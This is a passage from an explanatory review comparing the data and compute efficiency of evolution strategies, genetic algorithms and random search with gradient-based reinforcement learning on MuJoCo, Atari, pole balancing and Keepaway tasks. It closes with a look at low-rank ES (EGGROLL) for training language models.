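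They ran TRPO for 5 million timesteps and ES with six random seeds per task, and averaged the learning curves. They then measured how many timesteps each method took to reach a given share of TRPO's progress. The table gives the ES timesteps divided by the TRPO timesteps, so a ratio below 1 means ES used less data.

| Task | 25% of TRPO's progress | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
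| Swimmer | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 1.23 |
| Hopper | 0.53 | 3.64 | 6.05 | 6.94 |
| Walker2d | 0.41 | 5.69 | 8.02 | 7.88 |

On every task, ES needed fewer samples than TRPO to make a quarter of TRPO's total progress. To reach TRPO's final score, it needed fewer samples on three tasks, slightly more on the double pendulum, and far more on Hopper and Walker2d.

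 The geometric mean of the six ratios rises from 0.37 at a quarter of the progress to 1.5 at the end.

These ratios compare amounts of data. ES uses less computation per timestep because it skips the backward pass. If TRPO did only one forward and one backward pass per timestep (it does more), the worst data ratio, 7.88, would correspond to a computation ratio of about 2.6.

A survival bonus may explain why ES stalled on Hopper and Walker2d. Both tasks give the bonus at every timestep in which the figure has not fallen over, so standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps scores about 1,000 points. On Walker2d, ES reached 958 after 0.64 million timesteps but took until 12.9 million to reach 1,916. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, found that a close relative of ES got stuck with figures that stood still for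 a thousand steps. They suggest that the bonus helps policies with random actions, which keep moving anyway. If the same thing happened to ES, part of the sevenfold gap comes from the reward design.

### Atari games

Salimans and colleagues compared ES on 51 Atari games with A3C, a policy gradient method with a value function that many workers train in parallel. They trained ES for 1 billion frames on each game and compared its final scores with published scores for A3C, which had trained for 320 million frames. ES scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28.

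ES therefore used about three times as much data as A3C but about the same amount of computation, since each of A3C's 320 million frames required as much computation as three forward passes, for a total of 960 million. According to the paper, ES matched A3C on most games with 3 to 10 times as much data. That summary is a little generous, since ES lost on 28 of 51 games, and final scores do not show how many frames ES would have needed to match A3C on each game.

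The near-even count also obscures large differences on individual games. ES scored 11,200 on Kangaroo, where A3C scored 106, and 760 on Venture, where A3C scored 19. On Breakout, ES scored 9.5 against A3C's 551.6. On Q\*bert, ES scored 147.5 after a billion frames, against A3C's 13,752. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists a reference score of 163.9 for a random policy on Q\*bert, so ES had learned nothing useful on that game.

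Exploration in ES depends on how parameter noise changes the network's behaviour. With the standard Atari network, many perturbed copies took the same action whatever was on the screen, which gave ES little to select from. Salimans and colleagues fixed this by normalising each layer's activity against a fixed batch of reference frames, which made early policies more sensitive to small changes in the image.

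Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, asked whether ES needs its gradient-like form. They used a "canonical" ES from the 1970s, which makes 798 noisy copies of the current network, keeps the best few, and moves to their weighted average, without mirrored pairs or a modern optimizer. On eight Atari games, with three runs of each, it did as well as their own version of the Salimans algorithm, or sometimes better.

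| Game and training time | Salimans algorithm, three runs | Canonical ES, three runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alien, 1 hour | 3,040; 1,734; 1,522 | 2,679; 965; 885 |
| Alien, 5 hours | 4,940; 3,843; 2,253 | 5,879; 5,331; 4,581 |
| Breakout, 1 hour | 14.3; 11.8; 11.4 | 17.5; 13.0; 10.7 |
| Breakout, 5 hours | 26.1; 19.4; 14.2 | 105.7; 80.0; 12.7 |

Runs of the same algorithm vary too much to tell from three runs which ES is better. But scores clearly kept rising after the first hour, which corresponds to at most a billion frames, so the comparison with A3C used ES scores from partway through learning on at least some games.

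The network had about 1.7 million parameters. By the error formula for a linear fitness function, a gradient estimate from 798 independent candidates has a cosine similarity of at most about 0.02 with the true gradient, even before accounting for randomness in the game. ES still learns Alien, which is further evidence that the effective dimension of such tasks is far below the number of parameters.

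### Time, and what kind of policy ES finds

ES compares best with policy gradients on elapsed time. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated three-dimensional humanoid to walk, stopping at a score of 6,000. This took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine, which they call on par with other reinforcement learning methods, and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. The extra cores made training about 66 times faster but did not reduce the total work, which was about 200 core-hours on the single machine and 240 on the 1,440 cores. On Atari, ES trained for about an hour per game on 720 processors, compared with a day for A3C.

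The humanoids also walked in unusual ways, including sideways and backwards, which Salimans and colleagues never saw with TRPO. On the same task, Lehman and colleagues took policies of similar performance trained by ES, TRPO and a genetic algorithm, and randomly perturbed their parameters. The ES policies lost much less performance than the others. This is expected because ES optimizes a smoothed objective, which gives little weight to a high score that depends on exact parameter values.

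Benchmarks score only the unperturbed network, so they don't measure the robustness to perturbation that ES uses some of its data to gain. This slightly complicates the comparison of data efficiency. Lehman and colleagues leave open how useful that robustness is.

### Random search with linear policies

Mania and colleagues simplified the method further by replacing the neural network with a linear policy, in which each action is a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings. They trained it with basic random search, a simple ES that uses mirrored pairs of perturbations. Their version also divides each step by the standard deviation of the rewards, rescales the sensor readings to comparable ranges, and ignores the perturbation directions that gave the poorest results.

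The table shows the timesteps needed to reach TRPO's final score in the earlier experiment. The ES and TRPO figures come from Salimans and colleagues.

| Task | TRPO | ES | Random search, linear policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimmer | 4.59 million | 1.39 million | 0.06 million |
| HalfCheetah | 5.00 million | 2.88 million | 0.59 million |
| Hopper | 4.56 million | 31.6 million | 2.00 million |
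| Walker2d | 4.81 million | 37.9 million | 8.14 million |

ES needed 5 to 23 times as much data as random search, which also beat TRPO on three of the four tasks. In half of 100 runs on the humanoid task, random search reached a score of 6,000 within 21 minutes on 48 processors, or about 17 processor-hours. The fast ES run took 240 core-hours.

To separate the effect of random search from that of its linear policy, it can be compared with a policy gradient method that also trains linear policies. Mania and colleagues list published results for one such method, natural gradients. Random search needed 1,973 episodes on Hopper, against 13,920 for natural gradients, and 1,707 on HalfCheetah, against 11,250. Its lead was smaller on Walker2d (24,000 against 36,840), and it was slightly behind on the humanoid (142,600 against about 130,000). So with small linear policies, exploring in parameter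 space was competitive with exploring in action space.

There are reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. Mania and colleagues tuned their settings separately for each task, using the same three random seeds whose results they report, while Salimans and colleagues kept nearly all settings the same across tasks. Mania and colleagues also subtracted the survival bonus during training on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and the humanoid, but restored it for evaluation. They then repeated the experiments with 100 new seeds. About 70% of runs succeeded on most tasks, but only 20% on Walker2d.

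### "Tenfold" compared with what?

The Walker2d results show that how much more data ES needs than policy gradients depends heavily on the baseline. The common summary of these experiments, that ES needs up to ten times as much data, therefore means little unless it names the baseline.

On Walker2d, ES needed 7.88 times as many timesteps as the tuned TRPO of Salimans and colleagues. Mania and colleagues also quote another research group's TRPO results, in which it scored only about 800 on Walker2d after 5 million timesteps. ES passed 958 after 0.64 million, so the ratio against that TRPO would be below 0.13. Part of the change comes from comparing at a lower score, where ES always did well, but even there the ratio against the tuned TRPO was 0.41. Replacing ES with linear random search and keeping the tuned TRPO gives a ratio of 1.7.

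Off-policy methods are harder for ES to match in sample efficiency. An off-policy actor-critic trains one network to act (the actor) and another to estimate the value of actions (the critic), and both can learn repeatedly from stored experience. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a 2018 method of this kind, scored about 3,000 on Hopper after 2 million timesteps and 3,500 on Walker2d after 5 million, according to figures that Mania and colleagues read off published curves. ES scored about 10% more on both, but used 16 times as much data on Hopper and 8 times as much on Walker2d.

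On HalfCheetah, the score at which the methods are compared matters more than the ratio of data they use. ES reached a score of 2,386 with 0.58 times as much data as TRPO. Linear random search had reached 5,024, and SAC reached about 11,500 after 10 million timesteps. The ratio at 2,386 doesn't show how much data ES would need to reach 11,500, or whether it would reach that score at all.

### Learning Atari in two hours

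The gap grew much wider once researchers tried to use less data. The Atari-100k benchmark, described in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), gives an agent 400,000 frames on each of 26 games, which is 100,000 actions or slightly under two hours of play. The billion frames that ES used would take more than six months of play at the same speed.

Researchers usually report scores on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is a human player:

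$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Applying this formula to the ES scores on 19 of the 26 games gives a median of 0.44.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, a 2026 comparison of twelve agents, reports a median score over all 26 games of 0.917 for an agent called BBF and 1.045 for the paper's own method. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 1.286. All of these agents train by backpropagation, on 2,500 times less data than ES.

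Medians over different sets of games are only roughly comparable, so the next table compares scores game by game. It counts how often each agent beat the final score of ES, using up to nine games per agent. The scores for BBF and the original EfficientZero come from *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), which introduced BBF. The other agents' scores come from *NASDAQ* (2026) at 400,000 frames and from *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) at 10 million. PPO is a simpler successor to TRPO, and DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and trains inside it.

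| Agent | Frames | Games on which it beat ES at 1 billion frames |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BBF | 400,000 | 8 of 9 |
| EfficientZero | 400,000 | 5 of 9 |
| DreamerV3 | 400,000 | 4 of 9 |
| NASDAQ | 400,000 | 3 of 9 |
| DreamerV3 | 10 million | 7 of 8 |
| PPO | 10 million | 1 of 9 |
| A3C | 320 million | 28 of 51 |

ES used roughly 2,500 times as much data as BBF and scored lower. The exact ratio at equal scores is unknown, because ES may have reached its final score well before the billionth frame, and BBF may have passed that score well before its training ended. The papers also evaluate agents differently. Unlike BBF, PPO still scored below ES on nearly every game after 10 million frames. The policy gradient methods that ES was first compared with also use data inefficiently.

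Gradient-based agents differ in sample efficiency by similar factors. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) compares EfficientZero with DQN, an early Q-learning agent. DQN had a median normalised score of 0.959 after 200 million frames, and EfficientZero had 1.160 with 500 times less data, after 400,000 frames. Gradient methods now need fewer frames than ES used, even on the hardest games. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) outperformed the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games within 390 million frames, while ES after a billion frames was above human level on 7 of the 19 games with a normalised score.

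These agents need less data because they get more training signal out of each frame. ES reduces an episode to one number and discards the frames. A Q-learning agent stores them and trains on them many times. BBF does eight gradient updates for every action it takes, whereas DQN did one for every four actions. BBF also learns to predict its own internal representation of future frames. EfficientZero V2 learns to predict rewards and future states, then uses this learned model to search through possible actions. Predicting what comes next is supervised learning, with a right answer at every step, so backpropagation regains much of the advantage it had on images.

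BBF saves data by doing more computation per action. It makes eight updates per action, or 800,000 over 100,000 actions. If each update uses 32 stored steps, BBF does the equivalent of about 77 million forward passes. ES does about 250 million if it chooses an action every fourth frame. But BBF's network has around 39 million parameters, over 20 times as many as the network that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained with ES, so BBF may well have used more computation in total. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks together and averaged their value estimates. This raised the average normalised score over the middle half of runs from 0.84 to 0.96 on the same 400,000 frames, but took about eight times as many GPU-hours.

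### Newer tasks, and combining the two methods

Sarkar and colleagues tested ES and PPO on 16 newer environments, including grid worlds, simulated robots, physics puzzles and the game 2048. Every policy had three layers of 256 units. For each algorithm and environment, they tried 20 random settings and ran the best one with ten new seeds. They report returns relative to PPO, but they count wins only between low-rank and standard ES, not against PPO. Low-rank ES did better than standard ES on seven environments, about as well on seven and worse on two.

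The choice of environments also limits the comparison. Sarkar and colleagues picked environments that were neither trivial nor impossible for PPO, which is sensible if PPO is the baseline but excludes any task that ES can learn and PPO cannot. The Atari results suggest that such tasks exist, since A3C made almost no progress on Kangaroo, Venture and Freeway, while ES did well on all three.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues expect progress from combining the two approaches because each fails on different games. They observed that ES sometimes gets very high scores by exploiting a game, including through a bug in one game, and sometimes gets stuck in a poor strategy. Salimans and colleagues point out that one could add noise to both the parameters and the actions.

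A hybrid could also fix the most wasteful part of ES, which is that it discards the step-by-step information in each episode. An off-policy learner could store all the frames from the varied episodes that the perturbed policies produce, and train on them by backpropagation. The learner's network could then join the population as a candidate. Evolution would still contribute exploration and a score for whole episodes. How much data this saves would depend on how well the learner copes with experience from policies unlike its own, and the extra backward passes would use up some of the computation that ES saves.

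## Genetic algorithms: selecting networks without estimating a gradient

A genetic algorithm (GA) uses even less of the information in its candidates' scores than an evolution strategy (ES) does, because it uses the scores only to decide which candidates to keep, whereas in ES even bad candidates influence the update. When the objective is smooth, this wastes nearly all of the evaluations. Even so, GAs needed fewer attempts than most reinforcement learning methods of the 2000s on small control tasks, and in 2017 a GA trained networks with four million parameters to play some Atari games better than DQN, A3C or ES.

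### One generation

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, ran the Atari experiment with a deliberately simple GA. Each generation had four steps.

1. Score 1,000 networks on one episode each.
2. Keep the best 20 as parents and discard the rest. This is truncation selection.
3. Fill the next generation by repeatedly drawing one of the 20 parents at random, copying it, and mutating the copy by adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to every parameter.
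4. Carry the best network over unchanged, which is called elitism.

Elitism preserves the best network only if the search identifies it correctly, and one lucky episode can make a mediocre network look excellent. Such and colleagues therefore replayed the top 10 candidates for 30 more episodes each. This added 300 episodes to the original 1,000, so almost a quarter of all episodes went into choosing a single network.

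Many GAs also mix the parameters of two parents, which is called crossover, but Such and colleagues left it out for simplicity.

*Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) distinguishes two versions of truncation selection. In "plus" selection, parents compete with their offspring for a place in the next generation. In "comma" selection, the algorithm drops all the parents, even if they were better than all the offspring. Elitism applies plus selection to only one network.

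Because each network is its parent plus random noise, a computer can store it as a list of random seeds, one for the starting network and one for each mutation since. Such and colleagues compressed their final Atari networks by a factor of 8,000 to 50,000 this way, and machines could exchange networks by sending only the seeds.

### What the discarded scores are worth

The efficiency lost to truncation is easy to calculate on the linear slope used earlier for ES. Suppose a parent with far more than 1,000 parameters has 1,000 mutated copies. Let $z_i$ be the part of candidate $i$'s noise that lies along the gradient, in units of $\sigma$. Only $z_i$ affects the score, so good candidates have about as much of the remaining noise as bad ones.

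If the next step is a sum of the noise vectors with weights $w_i$, and the loss curves equally in every direction, then progress at the best step size is proportional to

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i z_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The numerator grows with the distance the step moves uphill, and the denominator grows with the noise in the step. Weighting every candidate by its own score, as ES does after removing the constant term, gives a ratio of 1,000 on average, or one unit per candidate.

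| What the next step uses | Relative progress |
| --- | --- |
| One network drawn at random from the best 20 | 5.9 |
| The single best network | 10.5 |
| Plain average of the best 20 | 117 |
| Plain average of the best 270 | 405 |
| Best 500, weighted by score | 500 |
| All 1,000, weighted by score | 1,000 |

A GA without crossover falls between the first two rows, because later rounds of selection also choose among the 20 lineages. It therefore makes roughly 1% of the progress that ES makes from the same evaluations.

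On a linear slope, discarding the worse half of the candidates halves the progress, because moving away from a bad candidate is as useful as moving towards an equally good one. But the biggest loss comes from copying one parent instead of averaging several. The 20 best networks all have noise that points uphill by about 2.4 units, while the rest of their noise is unrelated from one network to another. Averaging them keeps the shared uphill part and cuts the squared length of the rest by a factor of 20. Beyer calls this effect "genetic repair". It lets the algorithm use much larger mutations, since averaging removes most of the damage they do.

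A plain average makes the most progress when it includes 270 of 1,000 candidates, but that is still only 40% of the progress of a fully weighted average. *Quality Gain Analysis of the Weighted Recombination Evolution Strategy* derives the same ideal weights for any convex quadratic function, even if the loss curves more in some directions than in others.

Crossover between two parents is a weaker remedy. A child copies each parameter from one parent or the other, so the useless noise does not shrink immediately. But over several generations, crossover can separate a good mutation from the bad ones that arose with it, as sexual reproduction does in living populations. According to Beyer and Schwefel, early simulations by Ingo Rechenberg, one of the founders of evolution strategies, found that crossover made evolution substantially faster per generation, but not per evaluation.

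Large generations cause much of the waste. Beyer and Schwefel describe the original evolution strategy, which students in Berlin used in 1964 to adjust a jointed plate in an air flow. It changed all the variables slightly at random and kept the change unless the result was worse. On the landscape in the table, this method makes about 405 units of progress per 1,000 evaluations, as much as the best plain average. Because it tests one candidate at a time, it can build on each improvement immediately, whereas the GA tests 1,000 copies before it uses any of the results. However, the older method cannot spread its work over many machines, and it is easily misled by noisy scores.

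Treating the opposite of a bad direction as a good one assumes that fitness changes smoothly. Where fitness changes abruptly, both directions may be equally bad, and truncation selection has the advantage of ignoring how poorly the rejected candidates scored. The canonical ES that did well on Atari also discards poor candidates, but it averages the good ones.

### Balancing poles with very small networks

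A thousand evaluations are plenty for a network with only a few weights. Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen (2008), in *Accelerated Neural Evolution through Cooperatively Coevolved Synapses*, compared evolutionary methods with reinforcement learning on pole balancing, in which a controller pushes a cart back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright. The harder versions put two poles on the cart, one a metre long and the other 10 centimetres. In the hardest, the controller receives positions and angles but not velocities, so it needs some form of memory to determine which way the poles are moving.

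NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) evolves a network's structure as well as its weights. It starts with inputs connected directly to outputs, and mutations add units and connections. Each new connection gets a number that its descendants inherit, so when crossover combines two networks with different structures, NEAT can match the connections that share an origin. It takes unmatched connections from the fitter parent. New structure usually lowers fitness at first, so NEAT groups similar networks into species, and networks compete mainly within their own species.

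CoSyNE (Cooperative Synapse Neuroevolution) keeps a separate population of values for every weight in a fixed network. It builds complete networks by taking one value from each population, breeds the best quarter, and replaces the lowest-scoring values with the offspring. It then shuffles the values within each population, so that a good value that happened to be in a bad network is tested again in combination with different values for the other weights.

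The table gives the average number of balancing attempts before a controller kept both poles up for 100,000 time steps, or over 30 minutes of simulated time.

| Method | Two poles, velocities given | Two poles, velocities hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing of weights | 474,329 | 415,209 |
| Conventional neuroevolution | 22,100 | 76,906 |
| Q-learning with a neural network | 10,582 | no solution |
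| Recurrent policy gradient (10,000 steps only) | 4,981 | 5,649 |
| NEAT | 3,600 | not tested |
| CoSyNE | 954 | 1,249 |
| CMA-ES | 895 | 3,521 |

With velocities given, Q-learning needed about 11 times as many attempts as CoSyNE and 38 times as much processor time (153 seconds against 4). But it needed only half as many attempts as conventional neuroevolution. The policy gradient method also beat conventional neuroevolution by a wide margin, although it had an easier target. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that averages its selected candidates and learns which directions to mutate in, did slightly better than CoSyNE on this task. So the evolutionary methods differed more from each other than evolutionary methods did from gradient methods.

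When the velocities were hidden, none of the value-based methods made noticeable progress in about 12 hours of computation. Gomez and colleagues tested NEAT on this version only with a different fitness function, which penalised swinging the poles back and forth. With that function, NEAT needed 6,929 attempts, CMA-ES 6,061 and CoSyNE 3,416.

These figures are counts of evaluations, which use different amounts of data. An attempt ends when a pole falls, so a poor controller may use a few dozen time steps and a good one 100,000. The ratio in simulator steps could therefore be quite different from the ratio in evaluations.

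Random guessing gives a measure of a task's difficulty, because the average number of guesses needed is one divided by the share of random networks that solve the task. On the single-pole task with velocities given, guessing took 199 attempts, so about one random network in 200 solves it. Only CoSyNE did better, with 98 attempts, while a policy gradient method took 28,779. On the two-pole task with velocities, guessing needed about 500 times as many attempts as CoSyNE, so selection helped substantially there. Gomez and colleagues hoped their results would end the use of the single-pole task for evaluating learning systems.

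### Robot soccer and noisy scores

*Comparing Evolutionary and Temporal Difference Methods in a Reinforcement Learning Domain* (Taylor, Whiteson and Stone, 2006) compared NEAT with Sarsa on a harder task called Keepaway. Sarsa is a relative of Q-learning that updates its value estimates after every decision. In Keepaway, three simulated soccer players try to keep the ball from two opponents. The player with the ball sees 13 distances and angles and chooses whether to hold the ball or pass to one of two teammates.

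Sarsa stopped improving after an average of 89 hours of simulated play, and NEAT after 840 hours, or about 342,000 episodes. NEAT's final policies were better, and its lead was statistically significant from 650 hours onwards. It must have passed Sarsa's final level by then, so it needed at most about seven times as much data to match Sarsa. The ratio of the two stopping times is higher, about nine, but NEAT had a better policy than Sarsa when it stopped improving.

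Taylor and colleagues then changed the task to find out what limited each method. When they removed the noise from the players' sensors, Sarsa learned faster and better than NEAT. Unlike NEAT, Sarsa uses updates that assume the current observation contains everything relevant about the state of the game, and sensor noise violates that assumption.

They then also removed the noise from the players' movements and fixed the starting positions. One episode now gave a network's exact fitness, so NEAT needed 100 episodes per generation instead of 6,000. It learned faster than Sarsa and found much better policies. So in the original task, NEAT needed most of its data to average out randomness. Removing the randomness probably also made the task itself easier, since a policy only had to succeed from one starting position.

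In a follow-up, *Critical factors in the empirical performance of temporal difference and evolutionary methods*, Whiteson, Taylor and Stone (2009) added the mountain car task, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The new experiments confirmed that sensor noise hurts Sarsa's final performance more than NEAT's, while randomness in the task slows NEAT more than Sarsa.

They also found a weakness of gradient methods that had little to do with sample efficiency. NEAT solved mountain car with a single-layer network that had 20 inputs. Sarsa did poorly with the same kind of network and succeeded only when it used a table-like approximation of the value function. A policy network only has to give the best action the highest output, whereas a value network has to predict returns accurately, and its errors feed into its later training targets.

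The tasks in these three papers had 2 to 13 basic measurements as input, and very small networks could solve them. CoSyNE's controllers had one hidden unit, so its 954 attempts came to roughly a hundred per weight. Several of the tasks also hid part of the state, which harmed the value-based learners, and the neural networks those learners trained were often unstable before DQN made Q-learning with large networks practical. Neuroevolution's lead in this period is good evidence about problems with few parameters, but little evidence about how evolution compares with modern gradient methods on large networks.

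### Four million parameters on Atari

Such and colleagues applied their GA to DQN's Atari network, which has over four million parameters. They ran it five times on each of 13 games, with 1 billion frames per run, and compared its results with published ones for DQN, A3C and ES. The table gives their estimates of what each method used.

| | DQN | A3C | ES | GA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game frames | 200 million | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
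| Forward passes | 450 million | 250 million | 250 million | 250 million |
| Backward passes | 400 million | 250 million | 0 | 0 |
| Computation, in forward passes | 1.25 billion | 1 billion | 250 million | 250 million |
| Elapsed time | 7–10 days | about 4 days | about 1 hour | about 1 hour, or 4 on a desktop |

The GA used five times as much data as DQN and a fifth as much computation. DQN chose 50 million actions and trained on 32 stored steps after every fourth action, which required 400 million backward passes. DQN's total counts each backward pass as two forward passes. At that rate, A3C's total should be 750 million forward passes, so the published figure of a billion looks slightly too high.

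The A3C column appears to describe a longer run than the one Salimans and colleagues compared with ES, and the scores differ slightly.

| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | GA, 1 billion frames | GA, 6 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amidar | 978 | 264 | 112 | 143 | 263 | 377 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 1,674 | 649 | 714 | 814 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 | 2,255 |
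| Asteroids | 1,365 | 4,475 | 1,562 | 1,307 | 1,661 | 2,700 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 | 129,167 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 36 | 60 | 80 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 | 6,220 |
| Gravitar | 473 | 304 | 805 | 431 | 476 | 764 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 | 11,254 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 | 850 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 | −5,541 |
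| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 | 1,422 |
| Zaxxon | 5,363 | 24,622 | 6,380 | 2,538 | 6,180 | 7,864 |

Excluding random search and the longer GA runs, the GA, ES and DQN each had the best score on three of the 13 games, and A3C had the best score on four. The GA beat each of the other three methods on six games. Such and colleagues conclude that all four methods perform "roughly similarly", each doing well on different games.

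That conclusion is fair as a count of wins, but some of the differences in score were large. A3C scored 12 times as much as the GA on Asterix, and DQN scored 12 times as much on Enduro and seven times as much on Seaquest. One of the GA's six wins over DQN was by 476 to 473, on Gravitar. Such and colleagues chose five of the 13 games because ES did well on them, four because it did badly, and the other four in alphabetical order. They also picked the GA's settings from 36 options by testing on six of the same games.

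Running the GA for 6 billion frames improved its score on every game, and it then beat DQN on seven. This took 1.5 billion forward passes, so the two methods used similar amounts of computation, but the GA used 30 times as much data. Its longest run lasted 1,834 generations, or about 2.4 million episodes including the replays, which is surprisingly few at less than one per parameter. ES needed hundreds of thousands of candidates *per update* to match SGD on image classification, with smaller networks.

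### Random search on the same games

On Skiing and Venture, the GA's median score passed DQN's final score in the first generation, which consists entirely of random networks, so selection could not have contributed. Episodes were capped at 20,000 frames, so that generation used at most 26 million frames, compared with DQN's 200 million. By that measure, the GA was at least seven times as data-efficient as DQN on those two games.

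Such and colleagues therefore tested random search by itself. They evaluated randomly generated networks over about as many frames as the GA had used and kept the best one. The GA scored higher than random search on all 13 games, with a statistically significant difference on nine. But random search beat DQN on three games (Frostbite, Skiing and Venture), ES on three and A3C on six.

Some of the random networks played well. In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving rows of ice to build an igloo, and gets a large reward only for entering it. In less than an hour, random search found a network that built the igloo, went inside, and did the same on the next level, scoring 3,620. Its median score over 200 different starts was 3,170, so it hadn't just memorised one lucky sequence. DQN averaged 797 after more than a week of training.

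These games are probably easier than the early agents' scores suggested, and DQN and A3C probably did badly on them for reasons other than a lack of data. Such and colleagues suggest local optima, noisy gradient estimates, or poor exploration as possible causes. A network with fixed parameters behaves consistently for a whole episode, which may help it reach distant rewards that random single actions almost never reach. Later agents trained with gradients mastered the same games, so the use of gradients alone does not explain the early failures.

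Where random search beats DQN, a high score for the GA is weak evidence that selection is efficient. The GA's improvement over random search with the same number of frames is more informative. The GA scored about four times as high as random search on Frostbite and more than three times as high on Kangaroo, but only about 10% higher on Assault and Gravitar.

### Walking

The GA did much worse relative to ES on the simulated humanoid. The controller, a network with about 167,000 parameters, receives 376 measurements of the body and sets 17 joint torques. Such and colleagues used a population of 12,500 and kept 625 as parents. The GA's median score passed 6,000 after about 1,500 generations, while ES needed about 100. Such and colleagues report that the GA took about 15 times longer and performed slightly worse.

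The GA took 15 times as many generations as ES, and the gap in evaluations was probably much larger. The GA scored each network on five episodes, so its 1,500 generations took about 94 million episodes. Such and colleagues report that each ES update used 10,000 candidates. If each candidate ran for one episode, ES needed about 1 million episodes in total, and the GA used over 90 times as many.

Such and colleagues found the result surprising and could not explain it. One plausible reason is that the humanoid gets a reward at every step for standing and moving forward, so small changes to the network usually produce small changes in the score, which is when averaging helps most. The linear calculation still overstates the GA's disadvantage, predicting a gap of at least several hundredfold per generation, because it assumes that far more directions matter than there are candidates. If the effective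 dimension of walking is low, ES with 10,000 candidates has more than it can use, and the GA's disadvantage shrinks.

### A maze that rewards the wrong moves

In their last experiment, Such and colleagues used a maze in which following the reward leads to a dead end. A wheeled robot has 400 time steps to find a goal, and its input is an 84 by 84 pixel image of the maze from above. The reward depends on the straight-line distance to the goal. A robot that always tries to get closer ends up in one of several traps, and it can get out only by moving away from the goal, which temporarily lowers its reward.

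The ordinary GA got stuck in a trap. DQN and A2C (a close relative of A3C) also failed, even though they received a reward at every step. ES did worse than the GA. In 8 of 10 runs it stopped near an earlier trap, apparently because it could not reliably get through a narrow corridor. Too many of its candidates fail for the average score to rise, as on the narrowing ridge that stopped ES earlier. The GA had an advantage here because it can ignore the failures and keep the few candidates that got through.

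Novelty search, which ignores the reward, did reach the goal. It ran the same kind of GA on the same network, but replaced fitness with a measure of how unusual the robot's final position was. This novelty score was the average distance from that position to its 25 nearest neighbours among the final positions of the current population and an archive of earlier ones. Networks that took the robot somewhere new became parents, so the population gradually spread through the whole maze and eventually reached the goal.

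Novelty search depends on a good description of behaviour, and Such and colleagues supplied one by choosing the agent's final position in the maze. They also note that exploration methods might have helped DQN and A2C, and that a companion paper combined novelty search with ES. The maze result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of exploration than for any general superiority of GAs over gradient methods.

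Sample efficiency also can't be expressed as a ratio in this experiment, because a ratio compares how many evaluations two methods need to reach the same result, and only one method reached it. The ordinary GA might get there after enough generations, since random mutations could in principle produce any network, but the experiment only gives a lower limit on how long that would take. Comparing the methods at a score that all of them reached wouldn't help either, because the method that drove into a trap fastest could then appear the most efficient.

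## Training language models from scratch without backpropagation

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token (a word, part of a word or single character) in a large body of text from the tokens before it. Unlike in the maze, the model has nothing to explore, because the text supplies the right answer at every position. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient for a batch with about as much extra compute as two more forward passes. Evolution therefore loses the advantages it had in reinforcement learning.

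A network that starts from random weights has to learn spelling, grammar and facts, and many parameter directions probably matter for that. Fine-tuning narrows the search by starting from a model that already has most of this knowledge. Evolution strategies (ES) also discard most of the feedback. A sequence of 1,024 characters provides 1,024 predictions with known answers, but ES adds up the results into one score per candidate.

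### Making each evaluation cheaper

ES uses hardware inefficiently on large networks, regardless of how many evaluations it needs. Every candidate has its own copy of the weights, which the processor must read from memory to use once. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that a current graphics processor must do about 300 operations per byte it reads to be fully used, while ordinary ES involves less than one.

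Their method, EGGROLL, replaces the random matrix that perturbs each layer with the product of two much thinner ones. In the simplest case these are two random vectors, $A$ and $B$. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, a full perturbation contains 67 million random numbers, while the two vectors contain 16,384. If $M$ is the layer's weight matrix and $u$ is a candidate's input to the layer, then

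$$u\,(M + \sigma A B^\top)^\top = u M^\top + \sigma\,(u \cdot B)\,A^\top$$

The first term uses the same matrix for every candidate, so the processor can read $M$ once and apply it to the whole population in one large multiplication. The second term is the candidate's own correction, computed by taking one dot product and scaling the vector $A$ by the result. On a layer of this size, EGGROLL ran over a hundred times faster than ordinary ES, and at up to 91% of the speed of running the unperturbed model.

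EGGROLL is faster than ordinary ES because it requires less memory traffic. It needs no fewer operations per evaluation, since each candidate's input still has to be multiplied by $M$ and the correction adds about 0.03% more arithmetic.

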